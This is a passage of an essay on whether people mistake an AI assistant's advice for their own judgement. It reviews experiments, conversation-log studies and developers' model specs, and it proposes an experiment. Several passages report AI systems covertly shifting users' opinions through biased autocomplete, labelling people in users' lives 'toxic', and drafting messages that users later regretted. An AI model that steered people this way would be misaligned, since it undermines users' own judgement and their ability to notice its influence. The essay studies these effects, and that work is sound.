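Related evidence comes from advice between strangers. In *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people a Reddit post by a parent with a family problem, followed by one of four versions of a reply. The reply included information about the adviser, encouragement, both or neither. On a seven-point scale, people's willingness to follow the advice averaged 5.56 with both additions and 5.00 with neither. Each addition alone made no reliable difference. Information about the adviser makes it more obvious that a particular person is speaking, and together with encouragement it seems to have made people more willing to follow the advice. However, Lu did not compare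 "you should" with "I would", and a chatbot has no life story to share.

*CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people trusted chatbots less when the chatbots made claims about their own reasoning or pointed out that they were AI systems. Wording such as "As an AI, I think you should take it" might therefore identify the source of the advice without making the advice more convincing. But lower trust may not mean less influence, as the experiments on moral advice and donations suggested.

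*Objectification outperforms subjectification* distinguishes speakers who ask an audience to take their word for something from speakers who show how they know it. According to its title, the second approach works better. An assistant can give both its opinion and the evidence by saying "I would take it" and then listing the rents. Dana would then know whose opinion it was and have evidence to check.

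Some invented numbers show why the trade-off matters. Suppose 100 people read "You should take it". Fifty adopt the judgement, and 40% of those later believe it was their own:

50 × 0.40 = 20 people

Another 100 read "I think you should take it". The more personal wording persuades 60 of them, but only 30% of those later credit themselves:

60 × 0.30 = 18 people

The rate of misattribution among people who adopt the assistant's advice has fallen by a quarter, but the assistant has also persuaded ten more people, so the number who mistake its judgement for their own has hardly changed. In general, if adoption rises by a fifth, the rate has to fall by more than a sixth for that number to fall.

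That could still be an improvement, because more of the people who took the advice would know where it came from and could reconsider it. An experiment should also test whether they do.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could use Dana's situation. Participants would read about a job offer in another city and imagine having to decide. The experiment would have five stages:

1. **Prior view.** Half of the participants say which way they lean, how sure they are and why. The rest go straight to the assistant.
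2. **Advice.** The researchers randomly assign each person to one of the five wordings, to "I think you should take it", or to no advice. For half of the participants who get advice, the assistant recommends refusing the job instead.
3. **Decision.** Participants decide and send the employer a message. Those with the draft email can send it as it is, and the others write their own.
4. **Source test.** Half of the participants say where the judgement and the reasons came from straight away, and the other half do so a week later.
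5. **Second look.** After a week, everyone learns something new that counts against their choice, and they can change their minds.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants chose between options in personal finance scenarios, saw an AI system's response, and then kept or changed their choice. The new experiment should record prior views in the same way, but for only half of its participants, because stating a view first gives people a record that chatbot users don't usually have. Comparing the two halves would show whether having that record protects people from mistaking the AI's advice for their own judgement.

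Every version of an answer must give the same reasons and sound equally confident. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examines detail and confidence as two separate influences on what people believe, and either could hide the effect of a pronoun. Before the experiment begins, a separate group should therefore rate how sure each version sounds, and the researchers should adjust any version that sounds more or less sure than the rest. That would avoid the problem with "I would guess" in the medical experiment.

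The source test should cover the verdict and each reason separately. For each one, participants would say whether they had thought of it before the chat, worked it out during the chat, got it from the assistant, or never considered it. They would also say whether they agree with it, so that someone who knowingly adopted the assistant's judgement doesn't count as having made a mistake. The researchers should reword every item, because participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study could have inferred the source of an idea from the style of the sentence.

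Different people should take the immediate and the delayed tests, since answering once would help them remember the source a week later.

Some people who say they had already thought of a reason will be guessing, and others really will have thought of it before the assistant mentioned it. To allow for both, the researchers could prepare two sets of reasons and have the assistant give each person only one. If 30% of the people who got a reason from the assistant say they had already thought of it, and 12% of the people who didn't get it say the same, the difference of 18 percentage points comes from having read it in the assistant's answer.

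The researchers should calculate the guessing rate separately for each wording. A pronoun could change how people guess without changing what they remember, and an average rate across wordings would hide that.

An experiment would need about 300 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in misattribution from 20% to 30%, and about 1,100 per group for a rise from 20% to 25%. With groups of a little over 90 people, like those that saw doubtful answers in the medical experiment, it could reliably detect only differences of around 18 percentage points or more.

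People also care less about an imaginary job than a real one, and they may forget the details sooner. A smaller study of people facing real decisions could check whether the results are similar, although the researchers could not give everyone the same reasons.

### Which result would support which explanation

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Misattribution is lower with "I would take it" and "I think you should take it" than with "You should take it" and "The better option is to take it", which are about equal | Leaving out the speaker makes the source harder to remember |
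| It is higher with "You should take it" than with "The better option is to take it" | "You" resembles self-talk or puts people inside the scene |
| It is higher with "The better option is to take it" than with "You should take it" | "You" reminds people that somebody else is speaking |
| It is highest with "You already seem to lean towards taking it", including among people who had leaned the other way | People accept credit that the assistant gives them |
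| It is lower with the draft email, sent unchanged, than with the unmarked recommendations | Putting advice in one's own words matters more than whom the "I" refers to |
| The wordings with "I" reduce misattribution but move more people towards the advice | A clearer source comes at the price of greater influence |
| All the wordings give nearly the same result in large groups | Wording has little effect on whom people credit |

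The self-talk and inside-view explanations predict the same order, so an experiment would need another measure to tell them apart. If the inside view is responsible, "You should take it" should also improve people's memory for the practical steps of moving, as "you" improved memory for actions in the experiments by Ditman and colleagues.

The timing of an effect would also help explain it. If results already differ between wordings in the immediate test, the wording probably changed how people understood the advice as they read it. If the difference appears only after a week, forgetting is the more likely cause.

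The second look would test whether attribution affects scrutiny. Just before giving participants the new information, the researchers could remind a random half of them what the assistant had recommended, without repeating its reasons. Simply comparing people who credit themselves with people who credit the assistant wouldn't be enough, because those who credit themselves may have thought harder. If the reminder makes people more willing to change their minds, mainly among those who got the wordings that most often led people to mistake the advice for their own judgement, then losing track of the source had made them less critical. If the reminder makes no difference, people may hold on to an adopted judgement just as firmly when they know where it came from.

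## Experiments on whether people notice that advice moved them

Several experiments suggest that people underestimate how much an AI system has influenced them, although the most often quoted percentages don't prove it. Dana, for example, may remember that the assistant told her to take the job and still be wrong about how much difference it made. Researchers have tested this mistake more directly than the effect of wording advice as "you should".

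### Measuring influence that people miss

Nobody can observe what Dana would have decided if she hadn't asked, but researchers can estimate it for a group:

1. They randomly give some people advice and others none.
2. They compare the two groups' judgements. The difference is the influence of the advice.
3. They ask the people who got advice what they would have judged without it.
4. They compare those answers with the judgements of the people who really had none.

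Suppose 40 out of 100 people accept a job offer when they decide alone, and 60 out of 100 accept it after an assistant recommends it. Of the second group, 52 say they would have accepted without the advice. The advice persuaded 20 more people to accept, but the group's answers account for only eight of them, which leaves 12 who were influenced without noticing.

The question is hard, and people may also have reasons not to answer it frankly. Dana might say she would have gone anyway, since that sounds better than admitting that a chatbot talked her into it. People who won't admit they were influenced look the same in the data as people who didn't notice.

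A simpler method is to ask people whether the advice influenced them and count how many say no, but the count is easy to misread. If advice moves opinions by half a point on average, a quarter of the people may have moved two points and the rest not at all. Three-quarters could then truthfully say that the advice had no effect on them.

### Moral advice from ChatGPT

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, and some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others against. Participants then read one of these answers, along with a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a person can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the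 only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

The advice had a large effect, especially in the bridge version. There, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it argued against it.

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. Krügel and colleagues worked out what everyone's judgement would have been without advice if these answers were right. These hypothetical judgements still leaned towards the advice participants had read. If participants had been able to discount the advice, the hypothetical judgements should have been the same on average, whichever advice they had read.

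That lean is better evidence than the 80%. In the bridge version, ChatGPT's two answers produced a difference of 38 percentage points. If the groups were the same size, this could have come about with only 19% of people changing their judgement:

(63 − 25) / 2 = 19

Since 20% of all participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, nearly everyone who denied it could in principle have been right, but the hypothetical judgements suggest that some were wrong.

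The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each answer moved people from the judgements they would have made on their own. The researchers also analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who later correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. This could exaggerate the effect, because someone who disagreed with the advice and later misremembered it as agreeing with them would have been excluded, leaving too many people whose judgements matched the advice.

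*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up with 1,269 participants who passed the same checks, found a similar effect and a possible reason why people might underestimate it. Participants who followed the advice rated it as more plausible if they thought it came from ChatGPT than if they thought the same words came from a moral adviser. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers suggest that people may have rationalised their judgement afterwards. Someone who has followed an adviser they don't much respect has a motive to decide that the advice was obviously sensible, and may then easily come to believe they would have given the same answer without it. But the ratings came only from people who followed the advice, so the difference could also arise if people who doubt chatbots follow them only when the advice already seems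 plausible.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, included a group without advice. Their 165 participants answered dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, some after hearing answers that supposedly came from an AI system but were recordings played by a person. Answers with a sentence or two of justification swayed people more than bare answers did, and about as much as the unanimous answers of six other people. This conflicts with Krügel and colleagues' finding that reasons make no difference. However, participants had to answer aloud, and the study mainly measured how far they conformed, not whether they noticed the influence.

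### Autocomplete that takes sides

The largest experiments on unnoticed influence used software that suggests how to finish a sentence. In the first, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to argue for one side.

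Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The unfavourable assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few participants let the assistant write the post for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

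The participants' awareness depended on whether they already agreed with the assistant:

| | Assistant shared their opinion | Assistant opposed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | About 20% |

People who disagreed with the assistant were better at spotting its bias but less likely to report any influence. They may have reported influence less often partly because they accepted fewer suggestions. The question about influence was also broad, since an assistant can inspire an argument without changing anyone's mind.

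Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with a total of 2,582 participants, to try to rule out some other explanations for the shift in opinion (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

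In the first of these experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group used a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

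On a five-point scale, people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments can't explain all of its influence.

About 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, but Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which might mean only that they were counted in the average. Either way, a person who types over "testing helps colleges compare students fairly" has still read that argument and had to think about it.

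In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to see how each person changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, which used GPT-4, argued for the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. Participants who used it again moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not shift.

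Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. As with the 80% in the trolley experiment, many of them could have been right, because a shift of half a point doesn't require most people to change their opinions. To show that those who denied it were wrong, researchers would have to check whether that group's opinions shifted. Even then, people choose for themselves whether to deny it, so those who do may differ from others in ways that affect how their opinions change.

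In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected that knowing about the bias would protect people. People who know that a tool is biased may still not know which of their thoughts it has affected, or how far to correct for it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared alongside each suggestion.

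She also lists three possible reasons why writing with a biased assistant changes opinions:

- **Consistency.** People adjust the opinion they report to match what they have written.
- **Self-perception.** People are unsure what they think and infer it from what they have written.
- **Biased scanning.** The assistant's arguments come to mind more easily than those for the other side.

The experiments can't show which of these explanations is right, but the difference matters for Dana. The first two effects would influence her mainly if she wrote something in favour of moving, such as the acceptance email. The third could influence her as soon as she read four paragraphs about the salary.

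### Words in the user's own voice

An important difference between autocomplete and a chatbot's advice is that autocomplete continues the user's own sentence. Science News gives the example of a participant who began a sentence with "In my view," and whose assistant continued it with an argument against the death penalty. The participant's opening words had already presented the opinion as their own. When Dana asks a question in a chat, somebody else appears to answer it.

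Only one of the five ways the assistant could word its answer, the draft email, works like autocomplete. The half-point shift from autocomplete is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of "you should take it". The list of arguments is closer to an ordinary chatbot answer, and it had a weaker effect.

Even so, the comparison with the list doesn't show that the user's own voice caused the difference. Participants read the list before they wrote, whereas the suggestions appeared while they were working out what to say. Unlike the list, the assistant could also respond to each sentence. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same suggestions at the same moments, wording half as the user's ("In my view, testing is fair") and half as the assistant's ("I think testing is fair").

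Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, because then "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine."

### When people can see the adviser

In the experiment on personalised advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the AI's opinion was obvious. The 240 participants ranked three stocks by their appeal as long-term investments. They then discussed the stocks with an AI that opened with a statement such as "My ranking is", kept defending that ranking and regularly reminded them that the decision was theirs. The screen showed their ranking next to the AI's.

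Tailored arguments led more people to change their rankings and raised their average rating of the AI's influence from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. People therefore changed their rankings even though the source was clearly labelled and they had some awareness of its influence. These are group averages, so the people who felt the most influence may not have been the ones who changed their rankings the most.

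Moving toward the AI's ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the AI hadn't judged that order to be the best. The researchers had assigned it in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. Participants couldn't know this and took the ranking for the AI's own judgement, which is how it was worded.

Some people also moved towards advice they didn't rate highly. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most, partly because they had the most room to move, but they were less inclined to think the AI was right. Less experienced investors reported more influence than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29). They also changed their rankings more often, although that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

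People had less insight in an experiment on shopping. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, that a friend supposedly wanted. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some actual reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they hadn't yet seen. The researchers could then measure how much each source had changed the ratings.

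The AI summary influenced participants more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. One participant said, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of summaries they say they discount.

"Helpful" doesn't mean "influential", though. The summaries had much more effect when people read them before any reviews. A participant could accurately say that the summary changed their rating at the time and that the reviews were more helpful in the end. Participants also showed some insight into what had moved them, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it supports running a follow-up experiment more than drawing a firm conclusion.

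### Defending an answer that somebody else chose

People can be wrong about their own opinions even without an adviser. In an experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

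Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. It shows that a fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the stated reasons led to it. If Dana can give three good reasons for moving, she may have worked them out after deciding.

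Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues showed in 2018 that the effect can last. In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, participants answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly switched some answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions later in the session and again a week afterwards, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answers.

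This is the best support so far for worrying about an assistant telling Dana, "You already seem to lean towards taking it." She may start defending that leaning even if she didn't have it before. A follow-up question such as "What draws you to the job?" would then invite her to give reasons for it, and giving reasons made the shift larger in the experiment.

The assistant's remark should be much easier to reject than the false answers were, because participants believed those answers were their own. Dana would be reading an opinion about herself, hedged with "seem", and she could scroll up to check what she had written. She also has more at stake than people choosing between photographs of strangers, and probably knows her own feelings better than they did.

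### Knowing the source and still claiming the conclusion

Unnoticed influence differs from source misattribution, though the two are easy to confuse because people give themselves too much credit in both cases. Dana could say, "The assistant told me to take it, but I would have decided that anyway." She remembers correctly that the advice came from the assistant, but she may be wrong that it didn't change her decision.

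In the trolley experiment, people underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who had correctly identified both their adviser and its advice, so forgetting the source does not explain the underestimation. The researchers write that participants adopted ChatGPT's stance "as their own", but they asked participants what they would have judged without the advice, not whose judgement it was.

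If Dana has forgotten that an argument came from the assistant, she can reread the chat, but that won't show her what she would have decided without the advice. A note of what she thought before the chat would help more, although she might have changed her mind for some other reason.

People who overestimate what they can do alone might find it especially easy to believe that they would have reached the same judgement without an AI's advice. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026) seems relevant. In the study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately, which casts some doubt on Krügel and colleagues'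 proposal that better digital literacy would protect people from a chatbot's influence.

However, participants were estimating how well they had done with the AI's help. They could have guessed too high because they overrated themselves or because they overrated the AI. To find out whether using AI makes people overestimate their own abilities, researchers would have to ask participants how well they would do without the AI and then test them without it.

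The two mistakes may still be connected through people's memory of their earlier opinions. At the end of the 2023 autocomplete experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before they took part. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about the same, but their recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. The researchers mention this only as a flaw in a measure they needed for another purpose. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

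If that happened to Dana, she would believe she had wanted to go all along and that the assistant had merely agreed with her. She could remember every word of the chat and still think she had made the judgement first. Researchers could test for this in the wording experiment proposed earlier by also asking people, a week later, which way they had leaned before the chat.

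## What conversation logs, surveys and developers' rules show

Outside experiments, people choose their own questions and can rewrite what the assistant gives them, ignore it or send it unchanged. Logs of real conversations show that assistants supply many of the details in plans that users direct, and surveys suggest that people readily say that work they only approved is not theirs. Both are poor ways to detect when someone has mistaken an assistant's judgement for their own.

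### How common unmarked advice is

Leaving out "I think" matters less if assistants rarely do it. Suppose the omission raises from 20% to 30% the share of people who later credit themselves with the recommendation. It then adds five percentage points to the overall rate of misattribution if half of all recommendations lack the phrase, but only one point if a tenth do.

The belief that assistants often answer "you should" comes more from everyday experience than from an adequate count. Researchers have sorted large sets of conversations by who contributed what, or by how much users handed over to the assistant, but this doesn't show the grammar of the answers. Chatbots probably say "I" fairly often, since Cooperman complained about it, but many of those uses may be in sentences such as "I can help you with that".

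Researchers could not measure how often assistants mark advice as their own view just by searching for "I" or "I think". "I can help you weigh this up. You should take it" contains an "I", but the recommendation itself is unmarked. "In my view, the job is better" is marked, though it contains no "I". A single marker at the top of an answer may also cover a page of advice, so researchers would have to decide whether to count answers or individual recommendations. They would also need to repeat the count for new models, because developers keep changing how their assistants write.

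### Who adds the details

An assistant can shape a decision without recommending anything. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for measuring this. It divides a goal into an outcome, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, and requirements that can be checked one by one, such as a rest stop after lunch. Language models then judge whether the user or the assistant introduced each requirement, and whether something the other wrote earlier might have prompted it.

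The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. AI models contributed only 11–26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the task, but did nearly all the work of carrying them out. Their share of the shaping rose as the goals became more specific. In one comparison, they introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

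A small overall share can still include the detail that settles a decision. Dana's goal of making up her mind about the job is her own, but the assistant may add that moving makes sense only if her partner can find work within six months. If she accepts this condition, it could determine her answer.

Users also added requirements in response to something the assistant had written, and these became more common as conversations went on. In a small sample, the researchers attributed 60% of this influence to drafts, plans or other material the assistant had provided. It is hard to say whose idea such a requirement is. A traveller who reads a draft itinerary and asks for a later start has expressed their own preference, but might never have thought about start times without the draft.

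CoTrace can't tell whether the traveller had wanted a late start all along. It has only the messages to go on, so a wish that someone mentions for the first time after reading a draft can look like the assistant's influence. The AI judges also make mistakes. People who checked samples of their work found it more than 90% accurate, but they checked the identification of goals, requirements and influence separately. If each were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time:

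0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

An assistant seems to add more requirements of its own when people ask vaguely. In simulations where one AI model played the user and another the assistant, the assistant normally introduced 31% of the requirements. This rose to 70% when the simulated user could give vague directions. "Should I take it?" is similarly vague, because the assistant has to choose what counts as a good job unless Dana has already told it. However, real users may object to additions that a simulated user would accept.

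The real conversations with OpenAI's models also involved GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Current assistants could well take more of the initiative.

### When people hand over a decision

Programming and travel plans are quite different from Dana's problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also covered personal decisions, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations.

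The researchers looked for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral and other value judgements to Claude, or let it take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. They rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A case would count as mild if the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion about values but still makes the final decision, so Dana's single question about the job would probably be mild. Their example of a moderate case is "Tell me if I'm a good person", and their example of a severe one is "I only trust your ethical guidance".

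Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle involved at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In some conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged, and gave instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying.

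Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, partly because the words weren't their own. The researchers summarise their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me". These users had let Claude speak for them, but they knew the words were Claude's and hadn't mistaken its judgement for theirs.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. They detected no conversation in which a user had adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values. This may be very rare, or people may not notice it. The researchers relied on signs within the chat, such as regret, which Dana would have had no reason to express if she had taken on the assistant's priorities and believed they were hers. They also point out that people who have regrets may not return to express them.

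Misattribution is also a different problem from the one they were trying to measure, which is whether a judgement fits the person's values, whoever thought of it first. Dana could forget that a reason came from the assistant even though it expresses what she cares about. She could also remember that the assistant told her to put salary first, and follow that advice against her own values.

The classifications are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a case the human rated moderate would pass even if Claude rated it mild or severe.

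In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Tuor's concern that training on users' preferences can reward the wrong answers. But people who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may have had good reason to be pleased with the help.

### What people count as their own

When asked about work they have done with AI, many people readily say that it doesn't feel like theirs. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (August 2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. Respondents didn't feel that work was theirs when they had only approved what the AI produced. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt that work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth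 with the AI or rewritten its output.

People could feel that work was their own even when they couldn't have done it alone. Only 42% were sure they could have completed the task that felt like their own without AI, compared with 63% for the task that didn't. One respondent had stopped writing children's books because they couldn't illustrate them, and felt proud of the pictures that AI helped them make. The tasks that didn't feel like people's own were more often chores such as routine emails. Rejecting bad suggestions sometimes strengthened people's sense of ownership because it helped them work out what they wanted.

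So people don't automatically claim whatever an assistant gives them as their own. If Dana skims a plan for the move and replies "fine", she may never feel the plan is hers. But the survey is compatible with Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, in which people usually credited a chatbot with its ideas unless they had put those ideas into their own words.

The survey can't show how often people feel either way, because everyone had to give one example of each. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was biased. They recruited through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, and their respondents tended to be highly educated white adults in mid or late career who used AI heavily and could afford to pay for it. Of the 117 people who started the survey, 52 finished it. People who had completely forgotten an AI's part in a decision could not have given that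 decision as an example, so the survey probably missed the clearest cases of misattribution.

What people tell others is a poor guide to what they believe. Some respondents were proud of their work but reluctant to mention using AI because of the stigma. If Dana tells her mother that she worked everything out herself, she may still remember the assistant's help but be embarrassed about it.

Other people openly share the credit with AI. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many said that AI had made them more capable, and one linked her use of it to leaving an unfaithful boyfriend. Another said that when she was upset, AI gave her enough judgement to reach "that level of clarity for myself". She saw the clarity as her own but credited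 the chatbot with helping her reach it, which may well be accurate. However, the participants knew that the study was about AI, so they had a reason to think about its role that they wouldn't have when talking with a friend.

People may also change their account of who did what when they see a record. In another part of the CoTrace research, ten people planned a trip with an AI model and rated each side's contribution on a five-point scale. They then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation and rated the contributions again.

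| Contribution being rated | Average change | Average size of change, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own part in shaping the goals | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI's part in shaping the goals | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Own part in carrying them out | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| AI's part in carrying them out | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The largest change was in how much credit participants gave themselves for the execution, which fell by nearly two points. For shaping the goals, which is closer to the question of whose judgement it was, they ended up giving themselves slightly more credit on average and the AI slightly less.

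That small average combines larger changes in both directions. For example, if six people raised the rating of their own part by one point and four lowered it by one point, the average change would be +0.2, but the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, would be 1.0, as in the table. Some people may therefore have been taking too much credit for the goals and others too little.

Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had helped them notice something new about the conversation. One agreed with the final plan but remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions." Ten frequent AI users planning trips are far too few to show how common such surprises are. Kim, Mindel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have moved their ratings towards the scores on the screen. Showing some people deliberately altered scores would help test this. If their ratings followed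 the false scores just as closely, the original changes in ratings would be weak evidence that people had come to understand their conversations better.

### What developers ask of their models

A developer can change how an assistant words its advice for all its users at once. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

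*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it substitutes its own judgement for the user's. GPT can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what that person might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

This is a good reason for GPT not to tell Dana "You already seem to lean towards taking it" unless she has shown signs of it. It also counts against answering her question with an acceptance email she didn't ask for. "You should take it" fits the passage better, because it leaves the decision to her.

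Neither Newsroom America's summary nor Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI rule that GPT should mark a recommendation as its own, although news reports could easily leave out such a small detail. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and GPT is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the rules, which included a warm, empathetic and helpful default conversational style.

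General rules about honesty don't settle the matter either. OpenAI wants GPT to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Telling Dana that she has a leaning she doesn't have would be untruthful, but an assistant can sincerely say "You should take it" without adding "I think".

Another default could make unmarked advice more common. According to Constantin, GPT can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Dana's "Should I take it?" presumably counts as asking, but a model that has learned to sound objective might still answer with the impersonal "The better option is to take it".

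Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), sums up the company's aim as making Claude "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". That aim doesn't settle whether Claude should say "I would take it" or "You should take it". Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. If he is right, Claude's wording may depend more on the judgement it acquires in training than on a specific instruction.

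Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, take a firmer position on independent thinking. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own value judgements, even well-intentioned ones. Their research paper does not commit Anthropic to any particular wording.

Models might not follow even a clear rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Researchers could put the same personal questions to versions of GPT from before and after the update and count how often each version marks its recommendations as its own.

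## Who answers for a judgement the assistant supplied

If Dana takes the job and hates it, she has to answer for the decision, not the assistant. She will owe the rent on the new flat and an explanation to her partner, even if the assistant first suggested that moving was the better option. Forgetting where the judgement came from changes little about what she owes. It has more effect on whether she can explain the decision properly and whether anyone asks what the assistant's developer contributed to it.

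### Liable, answerable and feeling responsible

People use "accountable" in several senses. It can mean being liable, which is bearing the legal or practical consequences of a decision. It can also mean being answerable, which is being able to give one's reasons when asked. Feeling responsible is different from both, because people can feel guilty about things they didn't cause or feel no guilt about harm they caused.

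Liability mostly doesn't depend on where an idea came from. If Dana signs a lease, the landlord can demand the rent whether the plan was hers or the assistant's. But whether she remembers the assistant's part could affect what she does about a loss. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault. If the assistant invented a relocation allowance and Dana later remembers the error as her own misreading of the contract, she will see no reason to complain to the developer, whatever the complaint's chances of success.

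The harm to answerability is greater. When her partner asks in the spring why they are moving, Dana can say that they can always move back, which is a good reason even if the assistant supplied it. But she may not know whether she considered it in October or put it together afterwards, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that a fluent answer doesn't show which.

Forgetting where a judgement came from also makes mistakes harder to trace. The manager at Dana's new company, for example, approved a shortlist that software had ranked. If a rejected candidate asks why, the manager may reply that the candidate has never led a team. If the manager remembers this as a personal impression, nobody will think to check whether the software misread the CV.

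If Dana mistakes the assistant's advice for her own judgement, she may blame herself for all of a bad decision, including the part the assistant supplied. She may also hold the assistant less responsible if it convinced her that she was leaning towards the job all along, as users did in Hashemi Novin's thesis when a chatbot agreed with them. The company that trained the assistant may escape blame as well.

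### The case for owning what one signs

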